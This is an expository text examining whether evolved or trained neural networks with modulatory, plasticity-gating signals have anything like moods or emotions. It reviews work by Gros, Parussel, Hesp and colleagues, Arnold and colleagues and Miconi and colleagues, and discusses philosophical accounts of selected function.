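The test for carry-over would be modeled on the wheel-of-fortune experiment. An agent learns about one kind of tree and then receives either a windfall of food at home or nothing. Next it learns about a second kind with the same odds, and finally it chooses between the two. It should receive no food during these final choices, so that it can't keep learning. *A mechanistic account of serotonin's impact on mood* hid the outcomes from its participants for the same reason. An agent with a mood in Eldar and colleagues' sense would prefer the second kind of tree after a windfall. Researchers should also measure how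 readily the agent visits bushes it has never seen, because a change in thresholds would affect those visits before any learning.

A simulation allows a stricter comparison than any experiment on people, because researchers can run two copies of an agent that differ only in whether they receive the windfall. They could then copy the modulatory signal from the lucky agent into the unlucky one. If the unlucky agent then behaves as if it had received the windfall, the signal carries the effect. If nothing changes, the agent may be storing the same information in its weights or in a loop of standard neurons, and that stored information would still count as mood-like if it met the four requirements.

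One more population would serve as a control. In it, trees and bushes would each have rich and poor times independently of each other, so success with trees would not predict success with bushes. If success or failure with trees still changed how these agents responded to bushes, that carry-over would be a by-product of small networks with shared connections, and finding it in the other populations would be weak evidence that selection had favoured a mood.

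## What makes a modulatory signal affective

Recordings from two maze networks could not settle whether their modulatory neurons carry a prediction error, and nobody has found a mood in an evolved network. One could argue without such recordings that evolved agents have something like emotions, because they have neuromodulation and emotions in animals depend on neuromodulators. Whether this follows depends on how closely neuromodulation and emotion are linked, and researchers describe that link differently.

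### Emotion as a pattern of neuromodulation

The closest link between neuromodulation and emotion comes from Jean-Marc Fellous, the neuroscientist who wrote with Arbib on emotion in robots. Parussel and Smith, in *Cost minimisation and Reward maximisation*, summarise his 1999 proposal that emotion can be seen as continuous patterns of neuromodulation of certain brain structures. The structures he considered were the hypothalamus, the amygdala and the prefrontal cortex. Fellous wanted to combine theories that place emotions in particular parts of the brain with theories that place them in chemicals that spread through it. On his account, fear would be a way in which chemicals are changing how the amygdala and the structures connected to it work.

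In 2004 Fellous took the same functional approach to emotion as in his work with Arbib. He thought robots could share one function of emotion, which is to send simplified, high-impact information to several levels of a system at once.

His 1999 account does not cover a maze agent, because the agent has no amygdala. His functional account might, since a modulatory neuron that responds to a small reward sends a simple message with a large effect, though perhaps to only one neuron.

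### A preferred level that generates reward

The physicist Claudius Gros asks why some regulation in the brain is emotional when most of it is not. In Gros (2010), in *Cognition and Emotion*, he starts from the ways in which one neuron can influence another. A neuron's output is

σ = 1 / (1 + e^−(β·r − θ))

where r is its total input, β its gain and θ its threshold. A signal that adds to r is cognitive control, and a signal that changes β or θ is modulatory control. Suppose β and θ are both 1. With an input of 1, the neuron's output is 0.5. Adding 1 to the input raises the output to 0.73, and so does doubling the gain. With an input of 0, however, the output is 0.27, and doubling the gain leaves it there, while adding 1 to the input raises it to 0.5. Cognitive control can drive a silent neuron, whereas a change of gain only alters how the neuron responds to other inputs.

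Gros calls modulatory control diffusive when it acts on a whole region rather than on selected neurons. Dopamine is his example. The substantia nigra, one of its main sources, has about 7,200 dopamine cells with about 370,000 synapses each. He counts learning rates among the internal settings that neuromodulators change, so a gate on plasticity is modulatory control in his sense. The gate is diffusive only if it reaches many neurons, and many of the evolved gates don't.

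Diffusive control alone doesn't make a process emotional, because the brain also uses it for much routine regulation that nobody experiences as emotional. Gros adds the condition that an emotional control process has a preferred level of activity, set by the genes, and that departures from this level generate reward signals. In his example, an angry person tries things that might reduce the anger, and when one of them works, the drop in anger acts as a reward and reinforces that action. The genes specify only the level to which the anger should return, not the action, which could be shooing away a fly or settling a quarrel with a spouse. A neutral process has no preferred level, so changes in its activity don't generate reward signals.

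Gros's own example of a neutral process looks much like the gates in the mazes. *Emotions, diffusive emotional control and the motivational problem for autonomous cognitive systems* (Gros, 2009) describes a network that generates its own activity and also receives input from outside. When the input has clearly influenced that activity, a control unit releases a diffuse signal, and the connections from the input layer then change by a Hebbian-like rule. The signal gates plasticity, and Gros classes it as neutral.

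The same unit could serve an emotional function in a more complete agent. If its preferred rate were 10 releases per 100 steps, the agent would be "bored" at 2 and "stressed" at 50, and any action that brought the rate back towards 10 would produce a positive reward signal.

Gros offers this as a working hypothesis and says there is no direct clinical evidence for it. He also leaves open whether functional properties of this kind are enough to explain emotional experience.

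The condition is too broad on its own. Gros describes a robot that keeps its battery charge near a target and receives a reward signal whenever an action improves its chances of survival. Battery charge is regulated just as anger is, with a preset level and a reward for returning to it, yet he counts low charge as a basic survival drive, like hunger. The robot regulates a bodily quantity, whereas anger involves regulating a diffuse modulatory process, so the condition must also require that the thing regulated is a process of this second kind.

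Gros requires the activity of the modulatory process to produce reward by itself, even when the food has not changed. In the mazes, by contrast, food produces the reward input, which then affects the modulatory neuron. The 2008 model leaves little room for what Gros requires, because a modulatory neuron's output never enters another neuron's activation, so no neuron can directly detect how active the modulator is.

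Niv and colleagues' bees come a little closer to affective modulation. The exploiting bee's neuron P settles at 0.18, a value its genes fix, and departures from that value change the bee's weights. But the bee doesn't seek out flowers that return P to 0.18.

### Marks that hold across species

The neuroscientists David Anderson and Ralph Adolphs proposed in 2014 that emotional states in any species share general properties, which a researcher can look for without knowing what the animal feels. Four of them are useful here:

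- Valence: the state is positive or negative.
- Scalability: the state comes in degrees, and behaviour changes as it grows stronger. An animal may watch a distant threat and run from a near one.
- Persistence: the state outlasts the event that caused it.
- Generalisation: different events can cause the same state, and the state affects responses to things that did not cause it.

Persistence and generalisation correspond to two of the four requirements for a mood. Anderson and Adolphs don't require the other two, integration and feedback, so a short fright can qualify as an emotion.

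The marks are easier to apply to a simulated agent than Fellous's 1999 account because none of them is defined in terms of neuromodulators. A researcher could test each one by recording a signal while changing the agent's circumstances. Testing scalability, for instance, would require more than the two reward sizes in the mazes. If the large reward were 1.0 and the others ranged from 0 to 0.8, a scalable signal should grow as the reward received falls further below 1.0.

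A signal has positive valence if it makes the agent do more of what led to it, and negative valence if it makes the agent do less. A negative value in a recording does not establish negative valence, because the network can reverse the sign of any signal.

A single mark is also easy to find in things that have no affect. The heat from a radiator comes in degrees, lasts after someone turns the radiator off and affects everything in the room, but it has no valence and guides nobody's behaviour. The marks are informative only when one state in an agent shows several of them together.

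### Parussel's agents

Karla Parussel built agents to study emotion but declined to say that they had any. In *A bottom-up approach to emulating emotions using neuromodulation in agents* (Parussel, 2006), she promises never to label part of the system an emotion. She argues that if a researcher defines emotion, builds something that fits the definition and calls it an emotion, the result shows only that the definition can be implemented, not that it describes real emotions. She also observes that no anatomist dissecting a brain has ever been able to point to an emotion. Instead, she built a mechanism thought to give rise to emotion to see what it does.

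Her agent has a body with two resources, energy and water, and no surroundings. On each turn it picks one of ten actions, which raise or lower one resource by one or two points or leave it unchanged. If the network fails to choose, the agent loses two points of both. The network receives the size of the last change in each resource as an input, inverted so that a gain gives a weaker signal than a loss. It learns which actions keep its inputs weak.

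In one version, the input neurons also release two modulators, one for each resource. These act on the middle layer, where they change how sensitive neurons are to input or how likely they are to fire. This is activity modulation, and the synapses learn by a separate rule. To keep the two versions comparable, Parussel fixed where the modulators came from and where they acted, and evolution set their strengths and decay rates. The agents therefore don't show modulators arising by selection.

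Parussel evolved both versions on lives of 1,000 turns, and the non-modulating agents did slightly better. She then let both run for 10,000 turns. In the non-modulating agents, the neurons gradually stopped firing, the weights froze and the agent repeated its last winning action. The modulating agents kept alternating between the best action for energy and the best action for water, and occasionally tried others.

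The non-modulating agents had evolved to fit a life of exactly 1,000 turns. When she evolved new agents on lives of random length, up to 1,000 turns, the non-modulating ones no longer needed modulators to keep their neurons active, and they again did slightly better than the modulating ones. The modulators had protected agents from the effects of training on a fixed lifespan more than they had given them an ability the others could never have.

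The benefit was clearer when the inputs were noisy. Parussel added random errors to the input signals, ranging from zero to the size of the signals themselves, and measured the energy and water the agents had gained by the end. The table gives the highest and lowest averages across all noise levels, each for 450 agents built from one genome.

| Agents | Lives during evolution | Highest average gain | Lowest average gain |
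|---|---|---|---|
| Non-modulating | 1,000 turns | 1,658 | 262 |
| Modulating | 1,000 turns | 1,538 | 533 |
| Non-modulating | Random length | 1,552 | 227 |
| Modulating | Random length | 1,535 | 334 |

In agents evolved on fixed lives, modulation lowered the best result by 7% and roughly doubled the worst. In agents evolved on random lives, it barely changed the best result and raised the worst by nearly half. An agent that relies less on its senses performs slightly worse when they are accurate and better when they are inaccurate.

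When Parussel set the strength of modulation to zero, the modulating agents failed to choose any action about half the time and did worse than an agent choosing at random. Like the maze networks with disabled gates, these agents had come to depend on their modulators. But when modulation was their only means of adapting, they did not learn which actions were good.

She also tried to follow Doya by letting the modulators set the learning rate, but found that the agents adapted even when the learning rate was zero. Their random weights made some output neurons fire sooner than others. If an early action weakened the inputs, the slower neurons did not fire, and the agent stayed with that action. Adaptation stopped only when she gave every weight the same value and switched off the other mechanisms. An agent that has modulators and adapts is therefore not necessarily adapting through modulated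 learning.

Parussel regards the hunger and thirst signals as drives, not emotions, but her final chapter offers a theory of some emotions in which modulators select the parts of a brain that suit a situation. When a grazing animal senses a predator, for example, its modulators rise and push its brain out of a settled state. Once it runs, other modulators favour the circuits for fleeing and keep food or pain from distracting it. In this theory, observers call one of these evolved selections an "emotion" when its effect on behaviour is distinctive enough. Because her agents have no predators and nowhere to flee, they are too simple to test the theory.

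Parussel and Smith are less guarded in their shorter paper on the same agents, where they infer from the 10,000-turn runs that one functional use of emotions is to agitate the agent so that it does not settle. The thesis has nearly the same sentence with "neuromodulation" in place of "emotions". The experiment supports the thesis's version, but the paper's version also needs the argument that links neuromodulation to emotion.

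### The identity argument

Written out, the argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Neuromodulation realises emotion in animals.
2. These agents evolved neuromodulation.
3. So these agents have something emotion-like.

The first premise has good support if it means that every emotion involves neuromodulation. Gros says that there are probably no emotions without a concurrent release of neuromodulators, though he adds that the two are linked but not identical. On this reading, the conclusion does not follow, because neuromodulation could also occur without emotion.

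The conclusion follows only if the first premise says that all neuromodulation is affective. This is a much stronger claim, and evidence from the brain counts against it. Acetylcholine supports attention and memory formation. Parussel cites work on circuits that produce complex movements without sensory input, and on neuromodulators that switch such circuits from one pattern to another, which doesn't require anyone to be pleased or upset. Gros's neutral control unit is a similar counterexample in artificial networks, and it works by gating learning, the same mechanism that evolved in the mazes.

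The argument becomes trivial if its defenders call even these cases slightly affective. If "affective" covers every signal that changes how neurons respond or learn, then saying that an evolved agent has something emotion-like only repeats that it has modulatory neurons.

The second premise also has a weakness. In animals, particular chemicals, receptors and cells carry out neuromodulation, while in the maze agents it is a number that multiplies a weight change. The number and the chemicals both control how synapses learn, but they share little else. Applying the first premise to the agents therefore requires assuming that emotion is present wherever something controls how synapses learn. This is the earlier claim that all neuromodulation is affective, limited to neuromodulation that controls learning.

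Neuromodulation would be weak evidence of affect in the mazes, because modulatory neurons were also plentiful in the control runs where they had no effect.

Specifying the kind of modulation that matters can repair the argument. It might be modulation with a preferred level that generates reward, or modulation that has valence, scales, persists and generalises. The premises are then that such modulation realises emotion and that the agents evolved it. The conclusion now depends on the second premise, which can only be established by recording the signals and examining them.

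Two experiments raise doubts about the link between neuromodulation and affect. One produced a claimed code for affect in networks without modulatory neurons, and the other produced heavily modulated learning in which nothing was obviously good or bad.

### Fast rhythms for food, slow rhythms for predators

*Evolutionary computation for bottom-up hypothesis generation on emotion and communication* (Hesp, Heerebout and Phaf, 2021) uses "affect" to mean a basic neural process, not an experience. Positive affect codes for conditions that raise fitness, and negative affect for conditions that lower it. The paper follows up a finding that Heerebout and Phaf published in 2010. Networks evolved to control simple animals had unexpectedly begun to oscillate, and they oscillated faster near food than near predators.

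In the 2021 version, a round agent lives in a square world with ten plants and six predators that hunt it by smell. It has two nostrils and a motor on each side. Plants and predators give off the same two scents in opposite proportions, 2 to 1 and 1 to 2, so the agent has to do some processing to tell them apart. The network has four hidden neurons, which exchange signals with four more neurons in a loop. Its genome sets 64 connection weights, which stay fixed for life. The agent starts with five units of energy, gains more by eating plants, loses some by living and moving, and dies if it runs out or touches a predator. Its fitness is its energy multiplied by its survival time, averaged over twelve tests.

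Evolution began with 18 agents whose weights were all zero and ran for 10,371 generations. The last generation had 22 agents with an average fitness of 1,649, and 41% of them showed oscillations in response to food or a predator. Only the fittest agent, which scored 1,915, showed different frequencies for the two. Its hidden neurons oscillated twice as fast near a plant as near a predator.

Hesp and colleagues explain the difference in frequency by how readily the agent should change course. Neurons that favour different responses compete, and fast oscillations make it easier for a new response to win, while slow ones keep the current response in place. Fast oscillations therefore suit eating, when the agent should be ready to notice a predator, and slow ones suit fleeing, when it should not turn aside for a plant. The frequency sets how distractible the agent is, which is a plausible function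 for an affective state.

However, the evidence for the code is weak. Only one of 22 agents had it, and that agent scored 16% above the average in a world where plants and predators start at random places. Hesp and colleagues take its high fitness as a sign that the frequencies were adaptive, but they did not test this by changing the frequencies. If the frequencies were adaptive, forcing the oscillation near a predator to run at the frequency for food should have made the agent easier to distract and catch.

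It is also unclear whether the oscillation frequencies code for valence, because any network that approaches plants and flees predators has to be in different states near the two. If they do, a second good thing, such as water, should also produce fast oscillations, and a second danger should produce slow ones. This world contained only one kind of good thing and one kind of danger, so it could not test this.

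A second simulation raises more doubt. Hesp and colleagues started it from copies of the fittest agent and put two agents at a time into a larger world with separate zones for food and predators. The agents could smell each other at a distance and so could, in principle, signal. After 9,313 generations, the 17 pairs that oscillated had an average fitness of 2,169, and the 19 that did not had 4,740. These scores are not comparable with those of the first simulation, because they multiply the energies of two agents. The researchers suggest that separate zones made quick switching unnecessary.

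But the pairs still lived among food and predators, and the four fittest, none of which oscillated, spent 42% of their time in the food zone, compared with 27% for the whole population. They could seek food and avoid predators without the frequency code. This fits a code for readiness to switch better than a code for good and bad.

Even if the frequency difference is an affect code, it does not involve neuromodulation. The network has no modulatory neurons or reward input, its weights never change, and its oscillations arise from ordinary connections. By Gros's definitions this is cognitive control, and he holds that models of emotion built this way reproduce only secondary features of emotion.

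Hesp and colleagues claim to have modelled core affect, the positive or negative quality at the centre of an emotion, and say that evolutionary models have not reached full emotions. The two positions can both be right if a network can code for good and bad without neuromodulation but needs neuromodulation for an emotion. Neuromodulation would then not be what makes a signal positive or negative.

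### Modulated learning that stopped needing reward

In *Breaching the Bottleneck*, Arnold, Suzuki and colleagues (2024) evolved agents whose learning is modulated throughout and whose modulators never receive the reward. An agent starts at the centre of a plane, with a target at a distance of 1 in a random direction. It can take ten steps of at most 0.1 each. Its reward at the end is 1 minus its remaining distance from the target, so an agent that stands still earns 0.

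The task is hard because the agent sees the target in a rotated view. If the rotation is a quarter turn, a target to the right appears straight ahead. The rotation changes from one life to the next but stays the same for all 50 trials of a life, so each agent has to learn how its view relates to its movements. People face a similar problem when they hold a computer mouse sideways.

At the start, the agents could learn only by A2C, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm that adjusts weights according to reward. Mutation could then add modulatory projections. Each reads the activity of one group of neurons and, for every connection in another part of the network, produces a target weight ŵ and a rate β. The weight moves part of the way to its target:

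Δw = η · β · (ŵ − w)

Here η is another rate, which depends on the activity at both ends of the connections. With η and β at 0.5, a weight of 0.2 and a target of 1.0, the weight rises by 0.2. The modulators in the T-mazes scale a change that the learning rule determines, whereas these can set the target that each weight moves toward.

Arnold and colleagues evolved 100 agents for 1,500 generations, testing each on 64 different rotations. In the run they analysed, learning from reward appeared at generation 3, and modulators began to assist it at generation 5. From about generation 10, the agents could learn something by modulation alone. From about generation 100, reward contributed less and less, and by the end of the run the reward-based algorithm had stopped changing weights. Four other runs developed similarly.

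The final agent earned more than 0.9 per trial after 5 trials and reached its best level within 10. An agent using the standard algorithm without evolution needed over 3,000 trials, so the evolved agent learned more than 300 times faster. When Arnold and colleagues evolved the reward-based learner without modulators, it reached about 0.7 after 50 trials. When they evolved agents with modulators but no reward-based learning, fitness stayed near zero. Reward was necessary for this kind of learning to evolve, but was no longer needed afterwards.

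An agent can work out how its view is rotated without knowing whether its last move was a good one. The network receives that move and the target's position before and after it. Suppose the agent moves 0.1 to the right. The target is now 0.1 further to the left relative to the agent, but if the view is rotated 90 degrees anticlockwise, the target appears to have moved 0.1 downwards. That one observation is enough to identify the rotation. The final agents seem to work this way. On their first trial they all set off in similar directions and then curve towards the target, as if the first steps were a test.

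The modulators may still carry information about good and bad. Arnold and colleagues withheld the reward from them to make the results easier to analyse, so evolution had no chance to keep or drop it as an input. More importantly, rotating the agent's view does not change distances, so the agent can still see how far away the target is. Because the reward is 1 minus that distance at the end of the trial, a modulator could reconstruct something close to the reward from what the agent sees, and respond to getting nearer or further away. Arnold and colleagues do not report whether any modulator does this. The speed of learning makes it less likely that the agents depend on such a signal, since the direction in which the target appears to move is far more informative than its distance.

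Mutation was guided in this experiment too. For half the changes to modulatory weights, an optimiser adjusted the weights to make the modulators reproduce what the parent had learned, with more emphasis on the rotations where the parent had collected more reward. Reward therefore shaped the genomes directly, even though the modulators never received it.

Even with those cautions, the agents are an awkward case for the claim that all neuromodulation is affective. In the analysed run, modulation grew while dependence on reward fell to zero. If modulation were affective in itself, the final agent would be the most affective in its lineage, yet its modulators evidently only identify which way round its view is.

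### The systems compared

The table compares the evolved systems with Anderson and Adolphs's marks and with Gros's condition that a process generates reward by departing from a preferred level. "Untested" means that nobody has reported a recording or an experiment that would settle whether the system meets the criterion. The signal in Niv and colleagues' bees is the output of P, which gets its plasticity gate from elsewhere, and the signal in Hesp and colleagues' agent is the frequency of oscillation.

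| System | What the signal changes | Valence | Scalability | Persistence | Generalisation | Gros's condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze networks (Soltoggio and colleagues) | Learning | Partly, in two recorded networks | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |
| Bees (Niv and colleagues) | Learning and choice | Yes | Yes | No; only the weights last | Partly: one colour affects the other | No |
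| GasNet robot (Husbands and colleagues) | Activity | No; no reward input | Gas builds up by degrees; effect on behaviour untested | About ten steps | Gas reaches unconnected neurons; effect on behaviour untested | No |
| Parussel's modulating agents | Activity | Partly: signal tracks need | Untested | Brief; levels change rapidly | Untested | No |
| Fittest agent of Hesp and colleagues | Readiness to switch response | Claimed, in 1 agent of 22 | Untested | Untested | Untested | No |
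| Final agent of Arnold and colleagues | Learning | None evident; untested | Untested | Untested | Untested | No |

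## What an evolved origin adds

The criteria in the comparison above concern what a signal does, so a hand-written modulatory neuron could meet all of them. An evolved origin could still matter in three ways. Selection may give a signal a function that an identical hand-written signal lacks. If gating evolves repeatedly, that may help explain why animals have it. Selection may also make some outcomes good for an agent without anyone programming the agent to treat them as good.

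### A function that an identical network would lack

Some theories define emotions partly by what natural selection favoured them for. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse treats emotions as modes of operation that selection shaped to help animals deal with particular kinds of situation, such as threats. The psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby treat them as programs that evolved to coordinate the mind's other programs when a recurring problem arises.

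Philosophers of biology call such an effect a selected function. Zebras have stripes at least partly because stripes deterred biting flies, which helped striped ancestors leave more offspring. Garson, a philosopher who defends this account, defines a trait's function as an activity that caused the trait to reproduce or persist better than its rivals in a population. Because a trait's function depends entirely on its history, a trait can malfunction, meaning that it has a function its present condition prevents it from performing.

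The modulatory neurons in the double maze seem to qualify, since they survived the deletion test only where they could affect learning. It is less clear which of their effects selection favoured. They may have helped agents learn from a small reward, or mainly helped them produce the right sequence of turns. The second is plausible because agents evolved faster with modulatory neurons even when Soltoggio's extra inputs indicated where the food was. A researcher could repeat the deletion test with the gate working only at junctions, or only at the ends of the maze, to see in which case the neurons survive.

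Suppose a programmer who has never seen the printed double-maze network designs one by hand and, by coincidence, arrives at the same weights and learning rule, including C = −0.38 and η = −94.6. (Copying the published numbers would be a weaker test, because selection produced them.) In the same maze with the same random noise, the two networks make the same turns and weight changes. On the selected-function account, only the evolved network's modulatory neurons have the function of gating learning. The designed network's modulatory neurons do the same thing, but no ancestor's success explains why they are there.

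The programmer's intentions could supply a different kind of function. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), a book on how to interpret AI systems, considers whether an AI's purpose might come from its designers' intentions or from what promotes the AI's own survival. If a random-number generator, rather than a programmer, had produced the matching network, the network would have neither kind of function.

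If we cut the wire from the food sensor in both the evolved and the random network, both may stop learning where the food is. But only the evolved network then has a neuron that fails to do what selection kept it for. The neuron in the random network has merely changed. Garson similarly points out that if a part's function is only what its structure allows it to do, a crushed kneecap has not malfunctioned, because it just no longer allows the same movements. Many philosophers hold that a disorder requires a malfunction. If they are right, an evolved agent could have something like a mood disorder, but its random twin could only have an unusual mood.

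Those who consider only a trait's present causal role reply that history makes no difference to how the two networks work. Recording the signals, or copying a signal from one agent into another, would give the same results in both. Dong and Piccinini (2024), in *Rethinking Functions*, defend an account that also requires no history of selection. It defines a function as a trait's regular contribution to an organism's goals, such as survival and reproduction. According to *Selection is Inescapable*, a reply that defends the historical account, they argue that new mutations and newly invented artifacts clearly have functions although nothing has yet selected them.

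When a mutation in simulated evolution first adds a useful modulatory neuron, the neuron gates plasticity in that agent before selection has acted on the neuron. On the historical account of function, this gating has no function in the first agent but acquires one in its descendants, even if it works the same way in all of them.

However, Dong and Piccinini's account doesn't clearly treat the two matching networks alike either. A maze agent lives for a fixed number of trips whatever it does, so its modulatory neurons can't help it survive. They can help it reproduce, but only inside a program that copies successful agents. If the hand-written network runs outside such a program, its neurons contribute to neither goal, unless collecting food counts as a goal in itself. A stricter causal-role account, on which a neuron's function depends only on what it does, avoids this problem.

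Philosophers dispute whether selection run by a program confers functions. Some accounts refer only to natural selection, while Garson's also covers artifacts and learning within a lifetime. If such selection does confer functions, and if emotions must have selected functions, then the evolved neurons meet a requirement that their hand-written copies do not.

Meeting that requirement would not be enough to make the signal an emotion. Nesse's theory and Cosmides and Tooby's theory also require an emotion to adjust many processes together to suit a situation, and a gate on the synapses of one or two neurons adjusts only learning. Under the working definition of affect, by contrast, the hand-written network is as good a counterpart as the evolved one.

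### What repeated evolution shows about animals

If a trait evolves many times in separate lineages under the same conditions, it is probably useful under those conditions. Evolved networks might provide this kind of evidence. *Born to Learn*, by Soltoggio and colleagues, says the field aims to test the advantages of particular neural components and to derive hypotheses about how biological learning emerged, among other goals. The high success rates of modulatory networks in the bee and double-maze experiments look like strong evidence that changing rewards favour a gate.

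But in each experiment, every run began with the same parts, which the designers had chosen. The table shows what Soltoggio and colleagues supplied in the 2008 mazes and what they left to evolution.

| What the designers supplied | What mutation and selection settled |
|---|---|
| A type of neuron whose output scales learning at its target | How many of these neurons a network keeps and where their signals go |
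| One modulatory neuron in every starting network, and a 50% chance that each inserted neuron is modulatory | Which modulatory neurons survive |
| An input that gives the amount of food collected | Whether the network uses this input, and for what |
| A fitness score equal to the food collected minus penalties | Which behaviour earns a high score |
| A learning rule with four terms | The sizes and signs of the terms and of the learning rate |

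The 50% chance that an inserted neuron is modulatory is the least worrying item. At the 4% insertion rate, about 20 genomes in a population of 1,000 gained a new modulatory neuron in each generation. With a 5% chance, about two would still have gained one per generation, or 2,000 over the run. The chance affects how quickly modulatory neurons become available to selection, but it can't explain why they survived the deletion test in one condition and disappeared in the other.

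The supplied neuron type is a more serious limitation. Every network in the first generation already had a working gate, so the runs show that selection puts a ready-made gate to use, but not how a gate could arise from neurons that only excite and inhibit. In animals, the modulatory chemicals, the cells that release them and the receptors that respond to them all had to evolve.

Soltoggio and colleagues also modelled this part on animals, citing studies of a sea slug in which neuromodulation regulates conditioning, so some of the networks' resemblance to animal brains was built in. If a part copied from animals survives evolution, researchers learn that it is useful in that environment. They would learn more by offering several parts at once, such as neurons that gate learning and neurons that change gain, and seeing which survive when rewards change.

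Designers can also supply the signals' names. Claret, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Behavioral Evolved Substrates Through Neuromodulation and Activation Selection*, evolved small networks that had to perform five logical operations. Four signals, labelled dopamine, serotonin, noradrenaline and acetylcholine, switched each network from one operation to another. The researchers state that the labels "carry no physiological meaning". They chose the signal levels for each operation by hand. For example, "dopamine" was 0.95 for XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is on, and 0.10 for AND, which is true when both are. Evolution determined the network and each neuron's sensitivity to the signals. No run succeeded when the levels were the same for every operation, so the networks depended on modulation that was set by hand rather than evolved.

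These experiments also show that an evolutionary result can depend heavily on the search method. When every neuron had the same S-shaped response, no evolutionary run learned all five operations together. Runs got stuck at 75% on XOR, even with ten times as many generations. Gradient descent, which calculates how to change each weight to reduce the error, solved all five on the same architecture in every run at its better setting, typically within 190 steps. A mechanism's absence from evolved networks is therefore weak evidence that it would not help, and a mechanism that evolves often may be common partly because this kind of search finds it easily. Natural evolution also searches by mutation and selection, but with far larger populations, much longer histories and genomes that build brains in a different way.

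To link gating specifically to changing rewards, a researcher would also need populations evolved with food that never moves. If selection kept modulatory neurons in those populations too, changing rewards would be only part of the explanation.

### Whether anyone wrote in the valence

Nothing in the maze or the learning rule makes an input of 1.0 more attractive than 0.2. Suppose three agents walk the single maze perfectly and receive the food value through the same input. One goes back to an arm after finding 1.0 there and leaves it after finding 0.2, and it collects 98.8 on average. Another always turns left and averages 60. The third leaves an arm after 1.0 and goes back after 0.2, and it averages about 21.

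Selection favours the agent that seeks 1.0 because the program adds the food to its score. If the program subtracted the food instead, selection would favour the agent that seeks 0.2. The experimenters could also reverse the input, as Parussel did when she made a gain produce a weaker signal than a loss, and selection could then favour agents that sought the smaller number. So the positive valence of a large reward, in the sense that the agent does more of what led to it, comes from the agent's ancestry and not from the number itself.

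This differs from ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a programmer gives reward a positive sign in the learning rule, so even a new network tends to repeat rewarded actions. Randomly wired networks in the mazes do not have this tendency.

However, fitness in the mazes is the sum of this same number, minus penalties. The experimenters didn't design any network to seek large rewards, but their program copies the networks that collect them. A mechanism for using the input had to evolve, but the experimenters had already decided that food was good.

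A similar problem affects a claim about the humanoid robot iCub. *Artificial Emotion* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025), a survey of emotion in AI, reports that iCub robots with battery sensors move more cautiously as their power runs down. It calls this "anxiety-like" and argues that it arises because running out of energy threatens the robot's task, not because programmers labelled anything as an emotion. But if the programmers chose the task, they also made losing power bad. They left the robot to develop the caution itself, a freedom similar to that of the agents in the mazes.

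Animals have to solve an earlier part of the problem, because they receive no external signal of how much a mouthful of food adds to their chances of leaving offspring. Their nervous systems have to turn tastes and changes in the body into a signal that can guide learning. That signal depends on the animal, since the same food is worth more to a hungry one. *Subjective functions* (2025), a paper on where objectives come from, describes the usual reward signals in machine learning as external to the agent, because their definitions don't depend on any feature of the agent. The maze reward is external in this sense, because food is always worth 1.0 or 0.2, however much the agent has eaten. It is also in the same units as fitness.

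An experiment could let selection determine more by replacing the reward input with two sensations, sweet and bitter, each either present or absent. In some populations, sweet food would increase fitness and bitter food would reduce it, and in others the reverse. The location of each food would change during life, as before. If a modulatory neuron evolved to drive learning towards sweet food in the first populations and towards bitter food in the second, selection would have given each sensation its valence, although the experimenters would still have defined fitness.

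Some forms of simulated evolution use no fitness function. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), a collection of anecdotes from the field, compares selection by a fitness function to breeding, and compares experiments in which digital organisms compete for limited resources to natural selection. In these competitions, a resource is good for an organism if it helps the organism copy itself. If a modulatory neuron learned to respond to such a resource, its valence would depend much less on the experimenters' choices, although they would still have designed the resource and the rules for copying. The maze and bee experiments all used fitness functions.

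### Similar mechanisms without selection

Gradient descent, like evolution, can produce a network that controls its own learning. Miconi, Rawal and colleagues (2020) trained neuromodulated plasticity this way in *Backpropamine*, and believed they were the first to do so. After each lifetime or batch of lifetimes, their program estimates how small changes to the network's parameters would affect its expected reward and adjusts the parameters to increase it, without generations or competing genomes.

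Each connection has a fixed part, w, and a plastic part, h, which starts at zero in every lifetime. Its total strength is w + α·h, where α sets how plastic the connection is. At each step, the plastic part changes by

Δh = M · x_i · x_j

where x_i and x_j are the activities of the two neurons and M is a signal that the network itself produces. With w = 0.3, α = 0.5 and h = 0.2, the connection's strength is 0.4. If M is −0.5 and the neurons' activities are 0.8 and 0.5, h falls by 0.2 and the strength drops to 0.3. As with the gate in the mazes, a signal of 0 leaves the connection unchanged.

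In a second version, M acts on a fading record of recent activity instead of current activity. Miconi and colleagues based this on experiments in which dopamine influenced changes at synapses that had been active up to about a second earlier. This record could help a maze agent connect the food it finds with a turn it made several steps before.

In one test, the network had to learn which of four cues was the target. Each cue was a random string of 20 ones and zeros, and the cues were new in every lifetime of about 15 trials. On each trial, the network saw two cues, answered whether the target was among them, and received a reward of 1 or −1. Over ten runs, the modulated networks learned the task, while plastic networks without modulation and networks with fixed weights failed. When the four cues were short and never changed, the plastic networks without modulation also learned, though somewhat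 more slowly. Like the two mazes, these two tasks suggest that gating matters more as memory demands grow.

Recordings of M differ in sign between networks, as do those from Soltoggio's mazes. M responded to reward in every run that Miconi and colleagues plotted, but in one run it tended to go negative after a positive reward and positive after a negative one, and in another it did the opposite.

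Gating also helped on a task with no reward. Miconi and colleagues added it to a network that predicts the next word of a text, and measured prediction error by perplexity, where lower is better. The network scored 104.3 without plasticity, 103.8 with plasticity but no gating, and 102.5 with the best form of gating. The improvement is small, but it is another reason not to treat gated learning as affective in itself.

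Miconi and Kay (2025) later trained networks of this kind to work out the order of a list, in *Neural mechanisms of relational learning and fast knowledge reassembly*. The network saw two items at a time and chose one, then received 1 for picking the higher-ranked item and −1 otherwise. The items were new in every lifetime, and for the first 20 trials the network saw only neighbouring pairs, such as B and C. It then had to judge pairs it had never seen, such as B and F. In 28 of 30 training runs, the networks learned to do this well and in much the same way.

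The modulatory signal in the analysed network had two pulses per trial. The first came with the feedback and was negative whether the answer was right or wrong. The second came one step later and was strongly negative after a wrong answer but near zero or positive after a right one. This second pulse caused most of the learning, and it changed the network's ranking of the two items on display and of neighbouring items.

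The trained network's signal is strong after a failure and weak after a success, like the one Soltoggio recorded in a double-maze network. To count as a reward prediction error, it would also have to depend on how confident the network had been. The signal arose without mutation or selection of genomes, but the designers again supplied the modulatory output and the reward input, and the training again maximised the sum of the rewards. Given these parts and this goal, two quite different methods produced signals that track failure. This strengthens the case that such signals are useful and weakens the case that evolution is needed to produce them.

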